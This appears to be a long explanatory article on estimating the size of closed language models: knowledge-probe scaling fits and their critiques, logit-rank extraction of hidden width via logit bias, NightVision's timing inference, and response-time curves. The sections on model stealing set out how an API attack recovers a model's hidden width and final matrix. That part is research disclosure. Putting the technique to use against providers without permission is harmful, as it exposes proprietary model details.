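Nikolić tested models on famous texts, which even a small model can memorise. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, instead used questions so obscure that mainly large models answer them correctly. In the first version of his paper, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, from April 2026, he estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure circulated widely on Twitter. Two critics then corrected what they saw as the main errors and got 1.5 trillion. Li's revised paper gives 4.7 trillion.

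### How the test works

Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions and divided them into seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. GPT-5 generated 401 of them, nearly all for the easier tiers. About 82% of its candidate questions were easy enough for the first two tiers, regardless of the difficulty Li requested, because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned. For the harder tiers, Li took 557 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 from records of computer science researchers. The remaining 97 were mostly ones he had written or used in earlier versions.

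Six "landmark" models of increasing size determine each question's tier. A question goes into the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, or into tier 7 if none does. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong, a pattern that often means the question is ambiguous.

| Tier | Example | Answer | Landmark model |
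|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | Oslo | Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | Edward Elgar | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 1938 | Qwen 3 32B |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 1980 | Qwen 3 235B |
| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 1810 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 2006 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
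| 7 | Country where Tadekho Hill is located | Canada | None |

The questions about researchers ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. A model gets one point for a correct answer with evidence, and half a point if it names the right field but nothing specific. In the first version, a refusal scored zero and a wrong answer lost a point. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, marks the answers. The overall score is the average of the seven tier scores.

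Li fitted a straight line to the scores of open-weight models:

score = a + b × log₁₀(total parameters)

He expected a straight line because accuracy in each tier should rise along an S-shaped curve as models get larger. Accuracy in the easy tiers rises among small models and accuracy in the hard tiers among large ones, so the average of all seven tiers should rise fairly steadily. He estimated a closed model's size by putting its score into the equation and solving for the number of parameters.

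The first version used 89 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and the fit had an R² of 0.917. Li also left out one model at a time and predicted its size from the others. The median error was a factor of 1.59. For GPT-5.5, the 90% prediction interval ran from 3.2 to 29 trillion parameters. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 trillion.

### What the critics found

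The two critics, Benjamin and Lawrence, reproduced Li's results with his code and found that the code didn't match the paper. They published their results in the forum post *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*.

Li wrote that he counted negative scores in full, but his code raised them to zero. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, a small model that guesses at every question in a hard tier and gets 10% right and 90% wrong would score −80% for that tier. Raising such scores to zero mainly helped small models, which guess more often when they don't know the answer. Models with under a billion parameters averaged about 5% with this floor and −39% without it, while those with over 500 billion averaged 57% with it and 51% without it.

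Removing the floor therefore widened the score gap between small and large models. A tenfold increase in size corresponded to about 15 points on the original line and about 28 without the floor, so GPT-5.5's lead over the open models implied a much smaller difference in size.

The questions were also a problem. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 86 of the 345 researcher questions because at least two researchers with 50 or more citations shared the name. For example, they found four such researchers called Zhendong Su. They also flagged 45 Wikidata questions about places or institutions that shared a name with at least two others. One was about which country Cape Simpson is in. The listed answer was "Greenland", but there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. Two of the questions Li added by hand were faulty too. In total they removed 131 questions, or 9.4% (their counts by source add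 up to 133).

With both corrections, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence took the sixfold drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices, and stressed that the lower figure wasn't their own estimate of the model's size.

Their correction is also open to question. Removing the floor while keeping the original questions lowered R² from 0.917 to 0.815 and widened the prediction interval from a factor of 3.0 to a factor of 5.7 in each direction. One commenter on the post argued that any scoring formula is arbitrary, so there is no reason to prefer one that predicts known sizes less accurately. This is a reasonable defence of using a floor, but it does not justify describing the floor incorrectly.

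In his reply, Li accepted the criticism. He said he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, as a test of his own agent, and that nobody had reviewed the work. He had chosen the scoring rule by looking for a high R² on open models. He also reported that, across reasonable choices, his estimate for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the penalty, the floor and whether he fitted the line to all models or only to mixture-of-experts ones. He concluded that, at present, the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

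### The claims that survived

Three of Li's findings held up in every test that Benjamin and Lawrence ran. First, factual recall in open models rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their size. A tenfold increase in size added about 15 points whether they looked only at models below 30 billion parameters, only at those below 100 billion, only at dense models or only at mixture-of-experts models.

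Total parameters also predict recall better than active parameters do. In Li's first version, the R² for mixture-of-experts models was 0.79 with total parameters and 0.51 with active ones. The critics thought this exaggerated the difference, because most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range tends to lower R². When they compared errors in predicted size instead, the median error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. The test therefore estimates total parameters somewhat better than active ones, but the difference is modest.

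Finally, newer models don't recall noticeably more facts than older ones of the same size. Li tested this by adding the release date to his equation. If the Densing Law applied to rare facts, scores should have risen by about 1.3 points a month at a fixed size. In the revised paper, which covers 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Benjamin and Lawrence repeated the original analysis with adjustments for each developer and model family, and again without the landmark models. The effect of release date remained close to zero each time. By contrast, Li found that GPQA Diamond scores rose by about two points a month at a fixed size.

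This means that open models from 2023 can still help calibrate a test of models from 2026, which isn't true of tests of reasoning. But some improvement is possible within the interval. At its upper end, the number of parameters needed for a given score would fall 1.8-fold a year, or nearly fivefold over the whole period, which is still far slower than the 11-fold a year implied by the Densing Law.

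A commenter on the critics' post expected developers to put less effort into teaching models obscure facts, because training on generated text and reinforcement learning were more valuable. If so, the test would increasingly underestimate the size of new models.

### The revised estimates

In the revised paper, from July 2026, Li dropped the penalty for wrong answers, so no tier score can be negative and a floor would make no difference. He also removed 89 ambiguous or wrong questions, using a somewhat different rule from the critics', and calibrated on 93 models. The R² was 0.910. When he left out one model at a time, the predicted size was within a factor of two of the true size for 72% of the models, and within a factor of three for 86%.

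The new line rises by 15.9 points for each tenfold increase in size and passes through 24.2% at 1 billion parameters. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so its estimated size is

10^((82.6 − 24.2) ÷ 15.9) ≈ 4,700 billion parameters.

The 90% interval runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. For some models, the paper gives estimates with reasoning on and off, and the table below uses the higher one.

| Model | Known size | First version | Critics' correction | Revised paper |
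|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| GPT-5 | | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 5.3 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.6 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.74 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.0 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 0.68 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.67 trillion | 0.59 trillion | 0.56 trillion | 0.64 trillion |

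All three versions estimate DeepSeek-V3's size fairly accurately, but their estimates for GPT-5.5 differ more than sixfold. The first version's estimate for Kimi K2.5 was three times too high, which already suggested that it overestimated models near the top of the range. That version also put Claude Opus 4.6 close to Musk's figure of 5 trillion parameters for Opus. The revised paper's interval only just includes that figure, since its upper end is 5.1 trillion.

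The new scoring rule doesn't account for all the changes. In his reply to the critics, Li had already recalculated the first version's estimate for GPT-5.5 without the penalty and got 7.6 trillion parameters. The revised paper also applies no penalty, but gives 4.7 trillion. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning turned off fell from 1.7 trillion to 538 billion. Removing the ambiguous questions changed individual frontier estimates by less than 5%, so most of the drop must come from changes to the calibration models or the recorded answers. The R² barely changed, from 0.908 to 0.910.

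The estimates may change again. The project's code repository, Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026), was updated on 15 July, after the revised paper appeared. Anyone quoting a figure from this project should say which version it comes from.

### When refusals look like shrinkage

With reasoning turned off, the revised estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus models are:

| Model | Score | Estimated size |
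|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 892 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 538 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion |

Li doesn't believe that Anthropic cut the size of Opus by more than 80% in two releases, as these figures imply if taken literally. The later models refuse to answer much more often, and without a penalty for errors, a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer. A model that guesses when it is unsure will sometimes be right, so it will tend to score higher than a more cautious model with the same knowledge. The questions about researchers make the problem worse because they include an instruction to say so if the model doesn't know the person.

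Refusals can greatly lower a model's estimated size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the tier 5 questions and scored 72.6% overall. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85% of them and scored 51.1%. Li's formula gives 1.1 trillion parameters for the first and 49 billion for the second.

Claude Opus 4.1 is an even clearer example. It scored 56.1% with reasoning turned off and 70.7% with it on, which gives estimates of 101 billion and 847 billion parameters. Reasoning doesn't add parameters, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong by a factor of nearly three. Reasoning may raise a model's score by making it more willing to answer and by helping it retrieve facts it has stored.

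A penalty for wrong answers favours cautious models, but it creates a different problem. Li recalculated his estimates with several penalties, this time with the floor and with reasoning turned off for Opus:

| Points lost per wrong answer | R² | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.910 | 2.2 trillion | 538 billion |
| 0.25 | 0.936 | 1.6 trillion | 761 billion |
| 1 | 0.934 | 1.2 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
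| 2 | 0.920 | 1.3 trillion | 1.5 trillion |

When GPT-4.1 doesn't know the answer to a hard question, it nearly always guesses. It looks four times as large as Opus 4.7 if wrong answers carry no penalty, and slightly smaller under the heaviest penalty. R² is little help in choosing between these results. Li prefers no penalty because then there is no setting for anyone to adjust, although a small penalty fits the open models slightly better.

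Refusals plausibly explain the decline from Opus 4.6 to 4.8, but Anthropic may also have changed the model's size. Li looked for signs of this by checking whether two models gave the same wrong answers about rare facts, which separately trained models seldom do. Opus 4 and 4.1 gave the same wrong answer to eight of the nine questions that both got wrong, which fits Anthropic's description of 4.1 as an update of the same model. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 gave the same wrong answer to none of 15. This suggests that Anthropic trained a new model for 4.7, though 15 questions is a small sample, and Benjamin and Lawrence didn't check this part of Li's work.

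Li estimates that GPT-5.4 has 1.1 trillion parameters and GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion, and he thinks the increase may be real. But if a change in behaviour can make Opus look five times smaller, it could also make GPT-5.5 look several times larger.

Li treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. This is only partly justified, because the test can also overestimate a model's size. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its estimate is 1.5 trillion. The estimate for a closed model that has learned unusually many rare facts for its size could be too high even if the model often refuses to answer.

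### Why the good fit didn't make the estimates reliable

The calibration models range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and most of the R² above 0.9 comes from separating very small models from very large ones, which even a crude test can do. Among the mixture-of-experts models alone, which cover a narrower range, R² was only 0.67 in the revised paper. The closed models that people most want to measure are probably all large mixture-of-experts models.

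Small errors in the score also produce large errors in the estimated size. Because each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points, an error of one point changes the estimate by 16%, and an error of five points doubles or halves it. Five points is only about 65 of the 1,311 remaining questions, and a change in how often a model refuses can easily shift the score by more than that.

Li counts only two calibration points above about 1 trillion parameters, and both have problems. One is Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, which are the same size. Kimi K2.5 is the landmark for tier 5, so it answered every question in that tier correctly when Li sorted them, which inflates its score. The other is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose estimated size is 2.2 trillion parameters with reasoning and 181 billion without.

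The two DeepSeek-V4 models show how much depends on a few points. Suppose an outsider keeps the slope of Li's line but starts from the known size of one DeepSeek model instead of using the whole calibration set:

| Starting point | True size | Score | Implied size of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 74.8% | 0.9 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 77.3% | 3.4 trillion |
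| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 1.6 trillion | 60.1% | 42 trillion |

DeepSeek trained both models on nearly the same amount of text, so even models from one developer can differ greatly in how much they recall for their size. With reasoning turned off, the test ranks the smaller model as the larger one.

Li also excluded some open models from the calibration because they refused too often or because later training had damaged their recall. This makes sense for finding the relation between size and knowledge, but it means the 72% success rate applies only to models that passed this filter. Li could recognise a damaged open model because its score was far too low for its known size, but nobody can do this for a closed model of unknown size. The revised paper is also inconsistent about its largest errors. The text gives a prediction of about 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter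 Nemotron, while the results table gives 86 billion.

Another problem is that the strongest models have little room left to improve in the tiers that contribute most to the slope. Among the open models, tiers 3 to 5 account for 72% of the rise in the overall score, and tiers 6 and 7 for only 9%. GPT-5.5 already scores 99%, 96% and 95% in tiers 3 to 5. By Li's line, a model ten times as large should score 15.9 points higher overall, and nearly all of that gain would have to come from tiers 6 and 7. Their combined rise would have to be about 100 percentage points, ten times what a tenfold increase in size produces among the open models.

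Tier 6 will probably become more informative above a trillion parameters, as Li's S-shaped curves predict. But no other tier rises by more than 30 points per tenfold increase in parameters, so two tiers are unlikely to gain a combined 100 points. If the true curve flattens, the straight line will underestimate the size of very large models.

Tier 7 is a poor measure of knowledge. SmolLM2-360M, with only 362 million parameters, scored 18% on it, compared with 20% for GPT-5.5. The smaller model's score probably comes from guessing, since a model that names the right research field by chance gets half a point.

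Li's prediction intervals didn't account for most of these problems. They are based on how far known models fall from the line, and they are valid only if the line is right and closed models scatter around it in the same way. The first version's interval for GPT-5.5 started at 3.2 trillion parameters, so it didn't include the 1.5 trillion that the critics got by changing the scoring and removing bad questions.

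### What better calibration would need

More open models with over a trillion parameters would be the most useful addition. Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 has already helped, because its 2.8 trillion parameters extend the range of known sizes to well over half of Li's estimate for GPT-5.5. Amazon's Ergo and Mistral Large 4 would add data points near 1 trillion from two other developers. Li should test each of these models with reasoning on and off.

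Researchers also need to test the extrapolation. When Li left out one model, the others usually included both larger and smaller ones, so he was mostly testing interpolation. A harder test would fit the line only to models below, say, 300 billion parameters and predict the sizes of all the larger ones. The critics found a similar slope among small and large models, which suggests that the average error might be acceptable. The errors for individual models would show how much to trust an estimate for GPT-5.5.

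The test needs more questions as hard as those in tier 6, on more varied subjects. Questions about computer science researchers make up 43% of the last three tiers, so a developer that trains on more academic text could get a higher score without a larger model. Li found that a researcher's citations and a related measure explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognised the researcher. Creating widely used software often mattered more. Sorting questions by how often a fact appears online, instead of by which landmark model answers them correctly, would also remove the advantage that Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro now have.

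Researchers could ask every question twice, once allowing the model to decline and once requiring its best guess, to separate caution from ignorance. They could also include invented people and towns to measure how often each model makes things up. They should choose the scoring rule before they see the closed models' results, because several rules fit the open models about equally well but give very different estimates for the closed ones.

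Li has published his questions, so developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident. He estimates that his method can produce a new set in a few hours, which would let researchers keep some questions private. Having people check the new questions would take longer. Li had already put the Wikidata questions through ten rounds of checks and repairs, and the critics still flagged 8% of them as ambiguous.

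## Estimates from output probabilities and response times

Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some providers used to reveal enough of these probabilities for outsiders to work out the model's hidden dimension, or width. This is the number of values the model uses to represent each token internally, 7,168 in DeepSeek-V3 and 12,288 in GPT-3. Unlike the knowledge tests, this method needs no calibration models and can give an exact result. However, the width alone doesn't determine the parameter count, and OpenAI and Google have since restricted access to the probabilities.

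### Why probabilities reveal the width

At its last step, the model multiplies its internal list of numbers by a matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The list of scores is much longer than the internal list. GPT-4's vocabulary, for example, has about 100,000 tokens.

Suppose a tiny model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens. One prompt produces the internal numbers (1, 0) and another produces (0, 1). If a third prompt produces (2, 3), its five scores equal twice the first prompt's scores plus three times the second's. An outsider who has seen the first two lists of scores can build every later list from them without seeing the internal numbers.

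The rank is the number of lists that can't be built from the others. It can't exceed the model's width. For a model with a width of 4,096, the rank rises with each new prompt until it reaches 4,096 and then stops.

Rounding errors make the stopping point harder to identify, because they give each list a small independent component. Researchers therefore look for the point where the independent components suddenly become tiny. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on six open models with widths from 768 to 8,192. Its estimates were within one of the true width for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757 instead of 768, because 11 dimensions contributed almost nothing at the precision used.

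### What researchers recovered from OpenAI's models

Commercial services returned the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens, but they also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens through a setting called logit bias. Researchers could combine the two features to reconstruct the full list of scores. According to its blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the team had the idea in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on services like ChatGPT.

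With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured the width of five of its models:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five results were exactly right, but asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team also recovered the final matrix of ada and babbage, up to an unknown transformation, for $4 and $12 respectively. They saw no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, so it doesn't recover a whole model.

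The widths of ada and babbage are more informative than most, because OpenAI's GPT-3 paper lists the width of each model in that family. The model with a width of 1,024, probably ada, has 350 million parameters, and the one with a width of 2,048, probably babbage, has 1.3 billion. No such list exists for OpenAI's later models.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently used the same principle on a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for under $1,000. The drop came between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and corrupted data could only have made the reading too high. Corruption is plausible, since OpenAI's service sometimes gave different results for identical requests. But many models have widths that aren't powers of two, including GPT-3 and babbage-002.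 A width of 4,608, which is 36 × 128, would fit the reading without corrupted data.

Finlayson and colleagues noted that most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so GPT-3.5 Turbo probably had around 7 billion active parameters. They warned that its total could be much higher if it was a mixture-of-experts model. A higher total would be consistent with the figure of 20 billion in the paper that Microsoft researchers withdrew. A conventional dense model with a width of 4,096 would need about 100 layers to reach 20 billion parameters, roughly three times the usual number.

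### How providers restricted access

OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues warned them. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user reported that since 3 March 2024 the setting no longer changed the probabilities the service returned, though it still influenced which tokens the model chose. According to a reply to J_Kvt in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, Google later intentionally stopped returning any probabilities for the Gemini 3 models.

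Finlayson and colleagues had argued for leaving the access open because customers could use it to detect unannounced model changes, while competitors would learn little from the width.

Even full access wouldn't guarantee an accurate estimate, because a provider can add fake dimensions to the last layer that barely affect the output. Carlini and colleagues showed that this could make GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

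### Why width doesn't determine size

GPT-3 is wider than DeepSeek-V3 but has only about a quarter as many parameters. The difference can be much larger even between models of exactly the same width. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, list the dimensions of 39 open models, including these four with a width of 2,048:

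| Model | Layers | Experts per layer (used per token) | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | none | 1.24 billion |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | none | 1.48 billion |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 (8) | 6.92 billion |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 48 | 128 (8) | 30.5 billion |

Qwen3 30B-A3B has 25 times as many parameters as Llama 3.2 1B, though both have a width of 2,048. OLMo-2-1B and OLMoE-1B-7B also have the same width and number of layers, but OLMoE is almost five times as large because of its experts. Each expert has 3 × 2,048 × 1,024, or about 6.3 million, parameters. With 64 experts in each of 16 layers, they total 6.4 billion. The final matrix would have the same width if each layer had eight experts or 800, so the rank of the scores can't reveal the number of experts.

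The width is more useful for checking a claim about a model's whole design. For example, the layer sizes in the GPT-4 leak fit a width of 10,752. GPT-4's service was vulnerable to the attack in early 2024, but Carlini and colleagues didn't have permission to try it. Measuring that width would have been strong evidence for the leak, and measuring a very different one would have counted against it.

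### NightVision

Ellis and colleagues designed their method, NightVision, for services with the newer restrictions. It needs only the probability of the token the model outputs and the time until that token arrives.

The first stage estimates the width from the rank, as before. Because each answer reveals the probability of only one token, NightVision must sample a huge number of answers to build a table of the same tokens across many prompts. The independent components in this table shrink gradually instead of dropping suddenly, so the width can only be estimated. On 32 open models, the average error was 23%. Four estimates were exactly right and 12 were within 10%, but the worst were off by 49% to 64%. Even the largest number of samples was too small for Llama 3.1 8B, and the method underestimated its width of 4,096.

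The second stage uses the time to first token. When the input is long, a conventional model spends most of this time comparing the input's tokens with each other, so Ellis and colleagues use the approximation

time ≈ a + b × layers × width × (input length)²,

where they fit *a* and *b* to models of known design. With the width from the first stage, they can solve for the number of layers. They then calculate the parameter count by assuming that the model has the same general design as Meta's Llama models.

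For models above 3 billion parameters, the average error for both depth and parameter count was about 53% when the width was accurate. When Ellis and colleagues used NightVision's own width estimates, the average error in the parameter count was about 65%. For smaller models it was often over 100%.

The method was more accurate for the width of mixture-of-experts models, with an average error of 9%. Ellis and colleagues suggest this is because each token passes through fewer parameters. A simpler explanation is that the six mixture-of-experts models tested were all at most 2,048 wide, and narrow models need fewer samples.

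The parameter count is a much bigger problem for these models. With the default proportions, the last step amounts to

parameters ≈ 13 × layers × width² + 2 × vocabulary × width.

The formula correctly gives 8.0 billion for Llama 3.1 8B. But it has no term for the number of experts, so even with the correct width and depth, it gives 3.2 billion for Qwen3 30B-A3B instead of 30.5 billion, and 43 billion for DeepSeek-V3 instead of 671 billion. Both results happen to be close to the active counts. Where Ellis and colleagues had a model's real proportions, they used those instead of the defaults, which nobody could do for a closed model. They also say they haven't tested the timing estimates on mixture-of-experts services.

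The NightVision paper includes no tests on closed models, and the cost would make them difficult. NightVision needs over 2 × 10^11 tokens for a model with billions of parameters, which would cost about $2 million at $10 per million tokens. The median in the paper's tests was twice that. Most of these are input tokens, which are usually cheaper, but a frontier model is probably wider than any of the test models and would need more samples. The largest budget in the paper works out at 20 billion requests per model. At 1,000 requests per second, these would take nearly eight months, giving a provider plenty of time to notice.

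### How response time grows with input length

NightVision's timing formula also assumes that every layer compares each token with all the tokens before it, a design called full attention. The formula fitted Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models poorly because only a quarter of their layers work this way. The computation in the other layers grows in proportion to the length of the input. An outsider who assumed that every layer used full attention would count only about eight of the 32 layers in Qwen3.5 9B.

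Some closed models may have similar designs. In September 2026, Epoch AI measured the time to first token of two models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series and two Claude 5 models, on inputs of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. It turned reasoning off and asked for a one-word answer, so that reading the input would take up most of the time. It later added GPT-6 Astra. From the fitted curves, 10,000 more input tokens add this much time:

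| Model | Starting from 100,000 tokens | Starting from 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.07 s | 0.22 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.14 s | 0.32 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.23 s | 0.44 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.22 s | 0.22 s |

The two figures for each Claude model are the same because Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the data for both models. The Sonnet 5 data justify this because they show no sign of a curve. The Opus 5 data are much noisier and are consistent with either a straight line or a curve as strong as Terra's.

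Epoch AI concludes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models process long inputs very differently, and that Claude relies much less on full attention than OpenAI's models do. The companies' prices are consistent with this conclusion. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-5.6 requests above 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same price per token at any length.

OpenAI's models probably also use less computation for attention than conventional models do. In Terra's fitted curve, the part that grows with the square of the length equals the part proportional to length only at about 690,000 tokens, and in Sol's only at about 1.1 million. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the two parts would be equal at about 86,000 tokens in a conventional model as wide as DeepSeek-V3. The comparison is rough because the formula counts computation while the curves describe time, but the gap is large.

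None of this reveals how big the models are. Opus 5 takes about 1.7 times as long as Sonnet 5 to process each additional input token. This would mean that Opus has 1.7 times as many active parameters only if Anthropic ran both models on the same number and type of chips, at the same efficiency. A provider can give a larger model more hardware, which affects these times just as it affects generation speed. Even on equal hardware, the times would depend on the number of active parameters, not the total.

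The curve is also a poor guide to depth. Epoch AI found that its quadratic part was 59% smaller for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol. If the two models had the same width and ran on the same hardware, NightVision's formula would imply that GPT-6.1 Sol had 59% fewer layers. But OpenAI could have produced the same change by using full attention in fewer layers, without making the model smaller.

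## Where the estimates agree and how much confidence they deserve

Outsiders have published several estimates for some closed models, and a few of these estimates match closely. Most of the matches are not strong evidence, because the figures may share a source or describe different versions of a model.

### The estimates side by side

The table gives the main published figures for four models, in trillions of parameters. The revised *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* still shows the first version's figures in its main table of size estimates, so the July figures here for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6 come from putting the revised test scores into Li's revised formula. The range for the critics' estimate of Opus 4.6 comes from the error factor of 5.7 that Benjamin and Lawrence found.

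| Model | Estimate | Date | Method | Counts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.76 | June 2023 | Hotz's podcast remark | Total | None |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 | July 2023 | SemiAnalysis's unnamed sources | Total | None |
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | April 2026 | Obscure facts, first version | Total | 0.22–2.0 |
| GPT-4 | 0.62 | July 2026 | Obscure facts, revised | Total | 0.19–2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | December 2024 | Price and speed | Total | Factor of two |
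| GPT-4o | 0.2 | January 2025 | Copied from public articles | Not stated | None |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | April 2026 | Obscure facts, first version | Total | 0.24–2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | July 2026 | Obscure facts, revised | Total | 0.12–1.2 |
| GPT-4o | At least 0.11 | 2026 | Famous texts | Total | Lower bound |
| Claude Opus (no version given) | 5 | April 2026 | Musk's post | Not stated | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 | April 2026 | Obscure facts, first version | Total | 1.8–15.6 |
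| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.4 | Spring 2026 | Obscure facts, critics' correction | Total | 0.2–8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 | July 2026 | Obscure facts, revised | Total | 0.5–5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At least 0.43 | 2026 | Famous texts | Total | Lower bound |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 | April 2026 | Obscure facts, first version | Total | 3.2–28.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5 | Spring 2026 | Obscure facts, critics' correction | Total | 0.26–8.3 |
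| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 | July 2026 | Obscure facts, revised | Total | 1.5–15.1 |

The obscure-facts test estimates total parameters only loosely. Its figures are what Li calls "effective knowledge capacity", the size at which a typical open model would get the same score. They can't be compared directly with estimates of active parameters, such as the 78 to 155 billion that programmers calculated from the speed of Opus 4.5. A mixture-of-experts model could easily have that many active parameters and a total of 1.6 trillion, so a gap of a factor of ten or more doesn't mean the estimates disagree.

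Li's test is the only source in the table for GPT-4's size that doesn't rely on leaks. Its estimate is about a third of the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion, but it may well be too low, because GPT-4 declined to answer up to half of the tier 6 questions. The leaked figure is within the test's range of 190 billion to 2 trillion, but this supports the leak only slightly, because many other figures would fit that range too.

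For GPT-4o, the ranges from price and speed and from the revised test overlap between about 120 and 400 billion parameters. The two methods disagree much more about GPT-4o's size relative to GPT-4. Erdil judged GPT-4o to be about an eighth the size of GPT-4, while the revised test puts it at more than half the size, and the first version of the test put it slightly above GPT-4. Both methods could be partly right if GPT-4o stores over half as many parameters as GPT-4 but uses far fewer of them for each token.

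The difference matters to forecasters. The total number of parameters needed to match GPT-4's MMLU score fell 6.6-fold a year between the two models on Erdil's figures, but only 1.5-fold a year on the revised test's.

### The case of Claude Opus

In April 2026, two figures for Claude Opus seemed to confirm each other. Musk posted that Opus had 5 trillion parameters, and the first version of Li's paper gave 5.3 trillion for Opus 4.6.

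But Musk hadn't named a version, and Li's paper estimated five: 1.4 trillion for Opus 4, 3.2 trillion for 4.1, 3.4 trillion for 4.5, 5.3 trillion for 4.6 and 4.0 trillion for 4.7. Only the estimate for 4.6 was within 10% of Musk's figure, and any figure from 1.8 to 15.6 trillion would have been compatible with that estimate's range.

The match disappeared when the critics' corrections lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 1.4 trillion parameters. Li's own revision gives 1.6 trillion. Nikolić's test of famous texts suggests 0.5 to 3.9 trillion, if Opus 4.6 behaves like the open mixture-of-experts models he tested. The speed of Opus 4.5 suggests 0.8 to 4.8 trillion, depending on the numerical precision.

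The speed estimate shouldn't be averaged with the others because it is for a different model. Li found that on 33 hard questions that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both got wrong, the two models gave the same wrong answer only 9% of the time. This suggests that Anthropic trained 4.6 separately, so it may have a different size.

Musk's claim has lost its best support, but nobody has refuted it. His figure of 5 trillion parameters is still just inside the revised range for Opus 4.6. It is well above the range for Opus 4.7, which ends at 2.4 trillion, but that model refuses more questions, which probably makes the estimate too low. He may also have meant an older version, such as Opus 4.1. Anthropic charged three times as much for output from Opus 4.1 as from Opus 4.5, so the older model could be much larger, and the speed of Opus 4.5 would not be evidence of its size.

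Musk also put Claude Sonnet at 1 trillion parameters, which would make Opus five times as large. With reasoning turned off, the revised obscure-facts test gives 1.3 trillion for Opus 4.6 and about 760 billion for Sonnet 4.6, a ratio of 1.7. Nikolić's formula gives a ratio of 1.5. Comparing two models from one developer cancels out errors that affect both equally, such as those caused by unusual training data. But if recall improves more slowly above a trillion parameters, both ratios would be too low. The evidence favours one to three trillion parameters for Opus 4.6, though 5 trillion is still possible.

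### When a second estimate helps

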